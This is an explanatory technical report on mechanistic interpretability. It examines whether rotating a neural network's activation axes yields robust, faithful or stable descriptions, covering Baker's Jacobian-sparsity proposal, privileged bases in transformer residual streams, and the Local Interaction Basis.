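# Rotated representations of neural network circuits: whether they are robust, and where simple vector descriptions fail

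## The question, and the terms it needs

A rotated representation of a neural network describes the network's internal numbers along a new set of perpendicular axes. Between its input and its output, a neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, many of which have no known meaning on their own. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with which algorithms trained networks carry out, some researchers look for axes that separate these lists into quantities a person can understand one at a time. Rotation is a conservative way to change axes because it preserves every length and angle and can be undone exactly.

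In the summer of 2022 Garrett Baker, then a scholar in a training programme for AI alignment research under John Wentworth, proposed a simple version of the idea on the internet forum LessWrong. He suggested taking a small network that recognises handwritten digits and rotating its intermediate numbers until each one affects only a few of the numbers in the next step of the computation. A user called hobs asked in a comment whether the rotated network would be more robust than the original, in the way that Newton's theory of gravity improved on earlier models of the planets. In another comment, hobs took up a different reader's suspicion that the method only moved the difficulty from the network into the rotation. Hobs wrote that "some programs are irreducible" and that a circuit that has to simulate a complex nonlinear system may have no simple description in terms of vectors.

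The two comments are more closely related than they look. In the second, hobs added that a simple representation, if one existed, would be far more accurate and robust than the tangled original, and treated this as a reason to doubt that one exists. Does a network become more robust when someone rewrites it in simpler terms? And do some trained networks run programs that can't be described in simpler terms? The answer to one question may bear on the other. Both questions use words that have several meanings, and a small network is enough to distinguish these meanings.

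### A small network

Baker's digit network has a standard form:

output = M₃(NL(M₂(NL(M₁(input)))))

The input is an image of one digit, written as a list of pixel brightnesses. Images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Baker used, are 28 pixels square, so the list has 784 entries. M₁, M₂ and M₃ are tables of numbers called weights. Each row of M₁ holds the weights for one neuron, which multiplies every brightness by the matching weight and adds up the results. NL is a fixed nonlinear rule that acts on each neuron's sum separately; a common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second layer applies M₂ to the first layer's results in the same way, followed by NL again. M₃ then produces ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

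The nonlinear step is simple, but without it the three tables would multiply out into a single table. A dark pixel in the middle of the image would then count for or against an 8 by the same amount, whatever the rest of the image looked like.

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one image. Suppose each of the two middle layers has 100 neurons, so that the network has 89,400 weights. Each image then produces two activation vectors of 100 numbers each. These vectors change with every image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

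A training program sets the weights by running labelled images through the network, measuring how wrong the scores are, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person could read. Developers then usually test the network on images held back from the same collection, which are new to the network but similar to the training images. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the training images. They include digits written in chalk on a blackboard, sevens with a crossbar when the training set had hardly any, and images that somebody has altered pixel by pixel to produce a wrong answer.

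Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a trained network to a compiled computer program that an engineer has to understand without the source code. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its variables. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight of 0.3 between two neurons without knowing what the neurons represent. Olah argued for reading the weights because there are too many possible inputs to test. Even if each pixel of a digit image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits. The weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. But to read the weights, one first has to divide the activation vectors into parts that make sense separately, which is why the choice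 of axes matters.

### Axes, rotations and features

A basis is a set of axes for writing an activation vector as a list of numbers. In the neuron basis, each axis corresponds to one neuron, so each number is the output of one neuron.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and a nonlinear rule that lets some negative numbers through. A closed loop in the upper half of the image pushes the activation vector in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and a vertical stroke on the right pushes it in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). An image with a loop of strength 2 and a stroke of strength 1 gives the activation vector (1, 2), because 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2. Each neuron's activation depends on both the loop and the stroke. Along new axes in the loop and stroke directions, the same vector has coordinates (2, 1), which are the strengths of the loop and the stroke.

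The matrix R with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) carries out this change. It is orthogonal, meaning that its rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Multiplying by R preserves lengths and angles (both (1, 2) and (2, 1) have length √5), and multiplying by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped, undoes the change. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations. Reflections turn a space into its mirror image, and some methods use them too. Olah describes a more realistic case, in which the list of numbers that stands for a word inside a language model may have directions for singular against plural, male against female, and large against small, and a rotation could turn those directions into the axes.

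The neurons might already be good axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, in which each neuron of an ideal image classifier fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. There is some reason to expect this, because the nonlinear step acts on neurons one by one. Olah thinks this often encourages features to line up with single neurons, much as a processor with instructions for handling bytes encourages programs to store information in bytes. Yet many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A rotation can separate these if the underlying directions are perpendicular and there are no more of them than there are neurons. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular axes, so a third feature would have to overlap with them. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.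 One participant raised superposition as an objection to Baker's proposal. Another said that an unpublished draft from the AI company Anthropic, very probably *Toy Models of Superposition*, even suggested that the search for a readable basis may be a mistake.

"Feature" is hard to define well, and Olah considers several definitions. One is a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, but this excludes any feature that humans don't understand. Another is any function of the input, but then a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars, and the word no longer distinguishes natural units from arbitrary mixtures. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or perhaps as the things a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons, but admits that this is fuzzier.

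A workable compromise is to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The definition includes "uses" because a network can represent properties that play no part in its computation. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain the statistics of the activation vectors, from features of the model, on which the network's computation depends. In the digit network, some direction might track stroke thickness simply because thick strokes brighten many pixels at once. If no later layer's output depends on that direction, stroke thickness is a feature of the activations but not of the model.

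None of this requires a feature to be a direction. The forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* treats single neurons and directions as two rival ways of dividing up a network and holds that probably neither is right, a possibility this report leaves open for now.

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task or behaviour. In the digit network, it might be the neurons and weights that detect an upper loop, plus the weights that raise the score for 9 when that loop is detected.

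### How one layer depends on another

Features describe the state of a layer. To describe the computation between two layers, we need the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each number in the second layer changes as each number in the first changes. Suppose the loop and stroke layer feeds two scores. The first rises by 5 for each unit of loop, and the second rises by 10 for each unit of stroke. The entries below give the Jacobian first along the neuron axes and then along the rotated ones.

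| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Loop axis | Stroke axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Second score | −6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Both halves of the table describe the same network. Along the neuron axes every entry is nonzero, while along the rotated axes half the entries are zero and each score has a single cause. Baker's rotation was meant to make the Jacobian sparse, meaning that many of its entries are zero. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also take the Jacobian as the formal expression of the computation inside a component of a language model and train it to be sparse. Instead of a rotation, they use a kind of sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons, which a rotation cannot.

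A Jacobian is calculated for one input. If the nonlinear rule sets negative sums to zero, a neuron whose sum is well below zero still outputs zero after a slight change upstream, so its row in the Jacobian is all zeros. On the next image, the same neuron may be active and its row full of nonzero entries. So axes that make the Jacobian sparse for one handwritten 9 may not do so for another. One reader of Baker's post therefore suggested looking for a single rotation that makes the Jacobian sparse for many images at once.

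### Robust, faithful and stable

In hobs's question about a "more robust model", "robust" describes a network. A network is robust if it stays correct on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs. We measure this by comparing its answers with the correct ones, for example by counting how many chalk digits it gets right.

People also want a *description* of a network to be faithful, meaning that it predicts what the network does. This doesn't depend on whether the network itself is any good. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation fits a model, and argue that the notion is well defined.

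Robustness and faithfulness differ when the network makes a mistake. Suppose the digit network outputs "9" whenever it detects an upper loop and a stroke on the right, so it misreads the closed-top 4s that some people write. The description "it outputs 9 when there is an upper loop and a right-hand stroke" is faithful because it predicts the misreading. The description "it outputs 9 when the writer meant a nine" is a better account of digits, but it is less faithful to the network because it doesn't predict the misreading.

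Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 unfamiliar images. Description A gives the same answer as the network on 99 of them, including nine of the network's ten mistakes. Description B always gives the correct digit, so it agrees with the network on only 90. B is better than the network for reading digits, but A is more useful for predicting when the network will fail, because B would never predict a failure.

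Making a network simpler can mean three different things. An exact rewriting changes the basis but keeps the output the same for every input. A simplification also drops or rounds parts, for instance by setting the small entries of a rotated weight table to zero, which changes the output for some inputs. A replacement is a different model that someone adopts because it does the job better. If a simplified network is right more often than the original, that is a good sign for its robustness, but it doesn't accurately describe the original on the inputs where it corrects the original's errors.

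Unfamiliar inputs can also be a problem for faithfulness. Researchers choose a rotation using some set of images, and the resulting description may fit the network well on those images but badly on others. These images can differ from the ones used to train the network. If Baker had chosen a rotation using only images of 1s and 7s, an ordinary 8 would be out of distribution for the description, even though the network had been trained on 8s.

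A basis is stable if repeating the search with other images, or on a second network trained in the same way from a different random start, gives much the same axes. Axes that differ only in order or sign count as the same. A faithful description can rest on an unstable basis. Any rotation, even a random one, rewrites the activation vectors exactly, so two searches can find entirely different sets of axes that both describe the network correctly. But the two sets would divide up the network's work differently, which undermines the claim that the axes reflect how the network itself divides it.

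The word "irreducible" in hobs's second comment also has two meanings. It can mean that no description much shorter than the program produces the same behaviour, or that no method gets the program's results much faster than running it. A two-line rule that takes a million steps to run, with no shortcut to the result, is irreducible in the second sense even though its description is very short.

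## What an exact rotation changes and what it leaves alone

Take two weight tables in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. An input x becomes M₁x and then M₂M₁x. An orthogonal matrix R and its transpose Rᵀ cancel, so we can insert both between the tables and regroup:

M₂M₁x = M₂(RᵀR)M₁x = (M₂Rᵀ)(RM₁)x

The new first table, RM₁, gives the old hidden numbers along new axes, and the new second table, M₂Rᵀ, turns these into the old output. This holds for every x, so the rotated network makes the same mistakes as the original. If the original digit network misreads a closed-top 4 as a 9, the rotated one does too, and an image altered to fool the first also fools the second. An exact rotation therefore can't make the network immune to such images, though Hobs hoped it might. Any gain in robustness has to come from a further step, such as dropping small terms or retraining.

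### A small term that stops being small

Suppose a linear network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. The table gives the weights from each input to each neuron before and after a 45-degree rotation by R = (1/√2)[[1, 1], [−1, 1]].

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.414 | −0.071 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.414 | 0.071 |
| Rotated axis 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated axis 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each neuron mixes both inputs, but along the rotated axes the hidden values are 2x₁ and 0.1x₂, and the output is their sum. This rewriting is exact so far.

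Dropping the second value because it looks negligible, and describing the network as "twice x₁", causes an error that grows with x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the network outputs 2.1 and the short description gives 2, an error of 0.1. If x₂ rises to 50, the network outputs 7 and the description still gives 2, an error of 5. Someone who had only seen inputs with x₂ near 1 would have had no reason to expect the larger error. The rotation made the second term look like a separate part that one could drop, but the error came from dropping it.

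*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) does the same thing to full-sized language models. It first rotates a model's activation vectors onto their principal components, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. It then deletes the axes with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight tables. The rotation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so all of the loss comes from the deletion. With up to 25% of the parameters gone, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their score on a set of standard tasks, while the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. A later section examines the evidence on how far such a loss grows on unfamiliar text.

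### Why a rotation can't pass through a ReLU

Most networks do have a nonlinear step between their weight tables. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on the axes along which the numbers are written. Take h = (1, −1) and the same R as before. Rotating first gives (0, −1.414), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which R turns into (0.707, −0.707). When the rotation comes first, the ReLU erases everything, and no later table can recover it.

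A matrix A passes through a nonlinear rule σ if some matrix B satisfies σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which matrices pass through several common rules. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) restates the result for the ReLU, where these matrices only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. An orthogonal matrix can't stretch anything, so the only orthogonal matrices that pass through the ReLU are plain reorderings, which don't make a layer easier to read. *Relative Representations* (2024) similarly describes the matrices for GELU and sigmoid, two smoother rules, as a reordering times a diagonal matrix.

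*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied a random rotation to one layer of a trained network, froze that layer, and retrained all the others on the same data. Even after retraining, accuracy was considerably lower than before the rotation, and it fell further when the rotated layer was later in the network. A nonlinear step presumably acted on the rotated values before they reached the next weight matrix, because otherwise that matrix could have absorbed the inverse rotation.

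Baker's method avoids the problem by placing the rotation after the nonlinear step and undoing it in the next table:

M₂NL(M₁x) = (M₂Rᵀ)(R·NL(M₁x))

This is exact too. But R can no longer merge with M₁, because the nonlinear rule stands between them.

### Where a transformer allows free rotation

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a rotation of the residual stream can merge with the tables on both sides. The residual stream is an activation vector that the model keeps and updates for each word or word fragment in a text. An embedding table supplies its first value. Each block then takes a normalised copy of the stream, multiplies it by an input table, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output table and adds it back to the stream. A final table, the head, converts the stream into scores for the next word.

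Ashkboos and colleagues proved that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Multiplying the embedding by R rotates the stream from the start. Every input table absorbs Rᵀ, which cancels the rotation, so the neurons inside each block receive the same sums as before and the nonlinear operation gives the same results. Every output table absorbs R, so each block adds a rotated result to the rotated stream. The head absorbs Rᵀ and returns the original scores. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embedding, all the layers and the head have to share the same R because the blocks all add to one stream.

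The proof depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm, one common form, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves length, so the divisor stays the same. Usually RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which does depend on the axes. *QuaRot* (2024) handles this by moving the scales into the neighbouring weight tables before rotating. LayerNorm, an older form, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation generally moves that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues showed that the subtraction can also be moved into the preceding tables, leaving only RMSNorm. The condition is therefore mild, but rotating a LayerNorm model without this preparation produces a different model.

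Some vectors inside the blocks can also be rotated without changing the result. An attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at another by taking their dot product. Rotating both vectors by the same matrix doesn't change the dot product, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact to rewrite each attention head, one of several units that make such comparisons in parallel. In models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys through fixed angles, only rotations compatible with this encoding work. Feed-forward blocks, by contrast, apply a function such as the ReLU to each hidden neuron separately, so the neuron basis is built into their computation.

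### Axes that shouldn't matter but do

A basis is privileged when something in the network or its training makes its axes different from other directions. The hidden neurons of a feed-forward block have a privileged basis because of the nonlinear rule. The argument above suggests that the residual stream has none, since any rotated version of it would work equally well. But Tim Dettmers, who works on compressing language models, found that a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

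In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for a privileged basis in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve and rises when a few are extreme. It is near 1,280 for a vector with one dominant coordinate. If each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore a sign of a privileged basis, although a value of 3 doesn't prove there is none.

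The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3 along the original axes. When the researchers expressed the same activation vectors in randomly rotated axes, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the original axes were special.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the extreme values. But when the researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single learned scale, the extreme values remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme. Rounding was another possible cause, since computers store numbers with limited precision and it might help to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the trained model at random, its loss of about 3.02 hardly changed. The differences were much smaller than those between training runs with different random starts.

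They then trained new models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a block takes from the stream or adds to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and another used a different rotation at each point. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared when the vectors were rotated back into the axes in which the blocks compute. In the model with separate rotations, they nearly vanished in those axes too. The extreme values seem to build up only when many layers work along the same axes.

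That left Adam, the procedure that trains most transformers, as the main suspected cause. A gradient lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient entries have been. Its first step therefore keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so a gradient of (3, 0.1) produces a step proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, apply the same rule and rotate back, the step is instead proportional to (1.41, 0). Plain gradient descent would take the same step either way. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination.

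Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the suspicion on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Training with Adam gave a kurtosis of 140. Plain gradient descent gave 3.2, but the resulting model's predictions were clearly worse, even after eight times as many steps. They also built a version of Adam, called OrthoAdam, that applies a random rotation to the gradients, rescales them, and then rotates the result back. Training with OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0, and the model predicted text about as well as one trained with ordinary Adam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also reports fewer extreme coordinates with training procedures that rescale along learned, rotated axes.

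Adam is only part of the explanation. All of those runs by Kaul and colleagues used the single-scale RMSNorm and a modified attention rule that lets a head attend to nothing. When they kept OrthoAdam but went back to LayerNorm, kurtosis rose to 188, and with a separate RMSNorm scale for each coordinate it rose to 381. Elhage and colleagues were right that the effect doesn't require LayerNorm, but LayerNorm seems to be enough to produce it even when OrthoAdam removes Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes. Going back to the ordinary attention rule also brought back extreme values, mostly at the first position in the text.

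Kaul and colleagues suspect that the privileged axes in the stream don't represent anything meaningful in the input. The same coordinates were extreme whatever text the model processed, and they took this as a hint that those coordinates are by-products of training. The most conspicuous axes are therefore not necessarily readable features.

The same experiments are relevant to the suggestion in Baker's thread to test a rotated network by training it further. Two networks that compute the same function can begin to compute different functions as soon as Adam updates them. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple model, the product of two matrices. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when the space of all their weights is randomly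 rotated. This is compatible with Anthropic's rotated models training normally, because those rotations acted on the activations passing between blocks and left each block's weights on their own axes. A change in performance after further training would therefore be evidence about the training procedure as well as the basis.

### Whether the difficulty only moves into the rotation

One reader suspected that Baker's method only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The reply was that the rotation needs to be computed only once, and that it resembles translating a program from assembly code into Python, where the details of the translation are a lower priority once you have the Python script. This is a fair answer about convenience, but to know whether the new description is any shorter, we need to count the length of both.

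A d × d matrix has d² entries. If it is orthogonal, each of its d rows has length 1 and each of the d(d−1)/2 pairs of rows is perpendicular, which leaves d(d−1)/2 free parameters. That is 4,950 for one of the 100-neuron layers in the digit network and 8,386,560 for a stream of 4,096 numbers.

Rotations with that many free numbers can make a table look much simpler. Any square table becomes diagonal if we can choose one rotation for its inputs and another for its outputs (the singular value decomposition). For d = 4,096, the two rotations and the diagonal contain 2 × 8,386,560 + 4,096 = 16,777,216 free numbers, exactly as many as the original table had entries, so the new description is no shorter. Even a single rotation can make a square table triangular, with d(d−1)/2 zeros, whatever the table contains. A sparse table is therefore evidence of structure in the network only if it has more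 zeros than the rotation could have produced anyway, or if one rotation makes many tables sparse together.

The two-input example shows the same thing on a small scale. A single rotation made its first table diagonal only because the table's columns happened to be perpendicular. The same rotation gave the second table more nonzero entries. Along the original neuron axes, the output is √2 times neuron 2, and neuron 1 has no effect on it. So whether the rotated version is simpler depends on which table one looks at.

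An explanation's length needn't include a description of R if R acts on the residual stream and the aim is to describe what the model computes. R has been merged into the tables on both sides, and the rewritten tables are a complete model by themselves. The original axes were one arbitrary choice among many, so the explanation needn't say how to recover them. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) make a related point about counting parameters. If some of a network's parameters can vary freely without changing what it computes, they subtract that freedom from the total to get an effective parameter count. They conjecture that a description independent of all such choices would need only that many parameters.

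In Baker's digit network, R has to be counted as part of the explanation, because it comes after a nonlinear step and can't be merged with the table before it. Anyone following the calculation from pixels to scores has to apply R as a separate, usually dense, step. R also counts in a transformer when the explanation refers to the original model's activations, for instance to specify where a feature is or which direction to change. But an explanation that uses only k of the d axes needs to specify only those k, which takes dk − k(k+1)/2 numbers. Ten axes in a 4,096-dimensional stream take 40,905 numbers, about half a percent of what the full rotation needs.

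Using a separate rotation for each layer multiplies the number of values to specify and also requires conversions between the layers' axes along the stream. If the rotation changes with the input, the description must include the rule for choosing it. A rotation with no pattern takes d(d−1)/2 numbers to specify, but some rotations follow a one-line formula. For Llama-2 7B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, a patternless rotation takes 8.4 million numbers. That is about an eighth of one percent of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, but far longer than a one-paragraph account of a single circuit.

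### Why only rotations

Another reader asked why Baker used rotations rather than any invertible matrix. The derivation at the start of this section does work for any invertible A, with A⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. In a transformer, one reason to use rotations is that normalisation divides by the vector's length, which rotations preserve and a general invertible map changes unevenly. The digit network has no normalisation, so the reason for using rotations there must be different.

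One difference is that a general A has d² free numbers, about twice as many as a rotation. If M₁ is square and invertible, one can choose A = M₁⁻¹. The first table then becomes the identity, which is as simple as a table can be, but all its content has moved into the new second table, M₂M₁.

Stretching the axes also causes trouble. If an axis's units are made a hundred times larger, a hidden value of 1 becomes 0.01. It looks small enough to drop, but dropping it does the same damage as before. A search that rewards small entries in the Jacobian could succeed by shrinking the hidden numbers, without separating anything. Rotations prevent this because they keep the sum of the squared entries fixed, so if some entries shrink, others must grow. An error also has the same length whether it is measured along the rotated axes or the neuron axes.

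Restricting the map to rotations assumes that the features lie at right angles to each other. If a layer stores "loop" in the direction (1, 0) and "stroke" in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Rotations preserve this angle, so they cannot give each feature its own axis, but an invertible map that stretches the plane can.

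## Methods for finding a readable basis, and their results

A network has infinitely many rotated versions, and almost all of them are as hard to read as the original. Searching for a more readable one requires a numerical proxy for readability. Baker used the number of near-zero entries in the Jacobian. Later methods measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer, or how few words it favours.

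### Baker's search from the pixels

A detector for a line in the bottom right of an image has no use for the pixels in the top left. Baker therefore expected each useful quantity in the first hidden layer to depend on only a few pixels, and he treated the pixels as axes that need no rotation. His search then works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Compute J₁, the Jacobian of the first layer's activations with respect to the pixels, for one image. Find the rotation R₁ that makes R₁J₁ as sparse as possible.
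2. Rewrite the second layer so that it takes the rotated activations as its input. Compute its Jacobian J₂ and find the rotation R₂ that makes R₂J₂ sparse.
3. Do the same for the ten output scores, with a rotation R₃.

He measured sparsity with the formula

Sparsity(A) = −Σ 1/(|aᵢⱼ| + 0.1),

where a lower value is better. An entry of zero contributes −10, an entry of 0.1 contributes −5, and an entry of 1 contributes about −0.9. Most of the reward therefore comes from pushing small entries all the way to zero, while large entries can grow at almost no cost. Baker chose the formula because it gave him more zeros in practice than the usual norms, which also reward entries for being merely small.

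Gradient descent can't adjust the entries of a rotation matrix directly, because a slight change usually produces a matrix that is no longer a rotation. Baker instead wrote the rotation as R = exp(B − Bᵀ) and used gradient descent to adjust B, which can be any square matrix. The difference A = B − Bᵀ changes sign when transposed, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. R is therefore orthogonal for every B. In two dimensions, A has the form [[0, −θ], [θ, 0]], and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle θ. The formula never produces reflections, but this doesn't limit the sparsity score, because flipping the sign of an axis leaves the score unchanged.

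Baker gave only preliminary results, in replies to comments. The first and last layers of his digit network could hardly become sparser, while the middle layer changed drastically. For the last layer, the search returned the identity matrix, which means no rotation.

The layer sizes could produce this pattern whatever the network had learned. A rotation can force d(d−1)/2 zeros on any square table, and it can force the same number on a wider one. The next table shows how much this matters for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, assuming every neuron is active.

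| | Size of the Jacobian | Zeros that a rotation can always produce | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 100 × 784 | 4,950 | 6% |
| Middle layer | 100 × 100 | 4,950 | 50% |
| Output scores | 10 × 100 | 45 | 5% |

Baker's layers may have had other sizes, but any digit network of this kind has many more input pixels than outputs, and a rotation has the most freedom in the middle layer. The drastic change there would mean more if the same search produced a much smaller change in a network with random weights.

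Using a single image adds to the problem, because the Jacobian changes from one image to the next. Baker raised this issue himself when he offered 100 dollars for a better search procedure. He had hoped to save computing time by not averaging over every image, and asked whether a few would be enough. Using many images would also make the test harder to pass by luck. A single rotation, with 4,950 free parameters, would have to suit ten million Jacobian entries for a thousand images, compared with 10,000 for one image.

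A reader proposed another check, which uses the activations between two successive steps in the network. It finds the axes that make the step into these activations sparse and, separately, the axes that make the step out of them sparse. If the axes reflect how the network's computation is divided, the two sets should roughly agree. Baker doubted that they would, and said he had tried the most obvious approach rather than deriving a principled basis.

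### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024) presents a method that uses Jacobians from a whole dataset. The method first centres a layer's activation vectors and rotates them onto their principal components. It then drops the directions that hardly vary and rescales the others to variance 1, which statisticians call whitening.

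Next, the method computes the Jacobian from this layer to the following one for every data point and stacks these Jacobians into one table. For a thousand images and two layers of 60 neurons, the table has 60,000 rows and 60 columns. Its right singular vectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly a change along each one affects the next layer across the dataset. The method rotates the activations onto these directions, drops those with almost no effect, and scales each of the rest by the size of its effect. It works backwards from the output because each Jacobian must be expressed in the axes already chosen for the next layer.

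The whole procedure is therefore more than a rotation, since it also stretches the axes and deletes some of them.

Unlike principal components alone, the Jacobian step can discard a direction that varies a lot but affects nothing later, such as the stroke-thickness direction in the digit network. Bushnaq and colleagues also hoped it would make the interactions between layers sparse. Singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions for a single data point, but the team had no proof that they are the best basis for a stack of many data points and called them a guess.

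To test sparsity, the team estimated the strength of every interaction between directions in adjacent layers, then removed the weakest until performance fell below a set limit. A basis that needs fewer interactions to keep the same performance is sparser. The team compared the results with those for principal components throughout.

Their simplest case was a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a direction with one meaning should carry one frequency. The team trained five networks from different random starts and examined the ten most important directions in each of three layers. The table shows how many of these thirty directions have one frequency that accounts for more than 90% of the variance.

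| Network | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

Only the last network shows a gain. The method did better at discarding irrelevant directions. Across the five networks, the team counted about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feed-forward layer in only three.

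The results were more consistent for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The new basis had sparser interactions in every layer of all five networks. Keeping only 25 interactions between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. But these networks, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, were weak classifiers. Their accuracy was 46.6% to 48.4%, compared with about 41% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. The team expected the networks to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

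In each layer of these networks, the method found one direction that accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles. Among the principal components, the same distinction was spread over several directions. To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

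The rise in accuracy supports this reading. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along the direction, and the other 46% might have carried something else useful for classification, such as the difference between a ship and a truck. Overwriting the value erased that variation, which would probably have lowered accuracy if it had been useful.

However, the gain doesn't show that the network had become robust, because the researchers supplied each image's true category, animal or vehicle. Before the intervention, the network put about 12% of images in the wrong category. It identified the exact class of roughly 54% of the images it put in the right one. If it did equally well on the 12% once their category was corrected, its accuracy would rise by about 6 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 7. The intervention didn't improve the network's own method of telling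 animals from vehicles, so it can't help with a new photograph unless someone already knows the true category.

The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, a threshold they describe as relatively large and arbitrarily chosen. The new basis was only slightly better, and not reliably. Even after such a cut, two layers of 768 directions would still have between 29,000 and 118,000 interactions.

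The four most important directions in GPT-2 small were readable, but they tracked a word's position in the text, and principal component analysis also found them. Other directions were hard to describe. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the texts that produced a medium response. The results were somewhat better for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, where interactions were consistently sparser than with principal components. The team concluded that the method in its current form isn't suitable for large language models. They suspected that their central assumption was wrong and that language models store more features than a layer has dimensions.

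### Why Gaussian data leave the rotation open

After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so variance can't help to choose between rotations. If the activations also follow a bell curve, no other statistic of the activations can help either. The probability density of whitened Gaussian data in d dimensions is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x‖²/2).

The density of whitened Gaussian data at a point depends only on the point's distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. The data therefore have the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes, and the coordinates are independent in each case. If loop strength and stroke strength in the digit network followed a bell curve, it would be impossible to tell from the whitened activations which axes were loop and stroke.

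Features that are usually absent can be identified by their high kurtosis. Suppose two features have independent strengths, each zero on 90% of images and otherwise equally likely to be +√10 or −√10. Each strength then has variance 1 and kurtosis 10. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate mixes the two strengths, and its kurtosis falls to 6.5. A search for the axes with the highest kurtosis would therefore recover the original ones. If the strengths were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 3 at every angle, and the search could not distinguish the original axes from any others.

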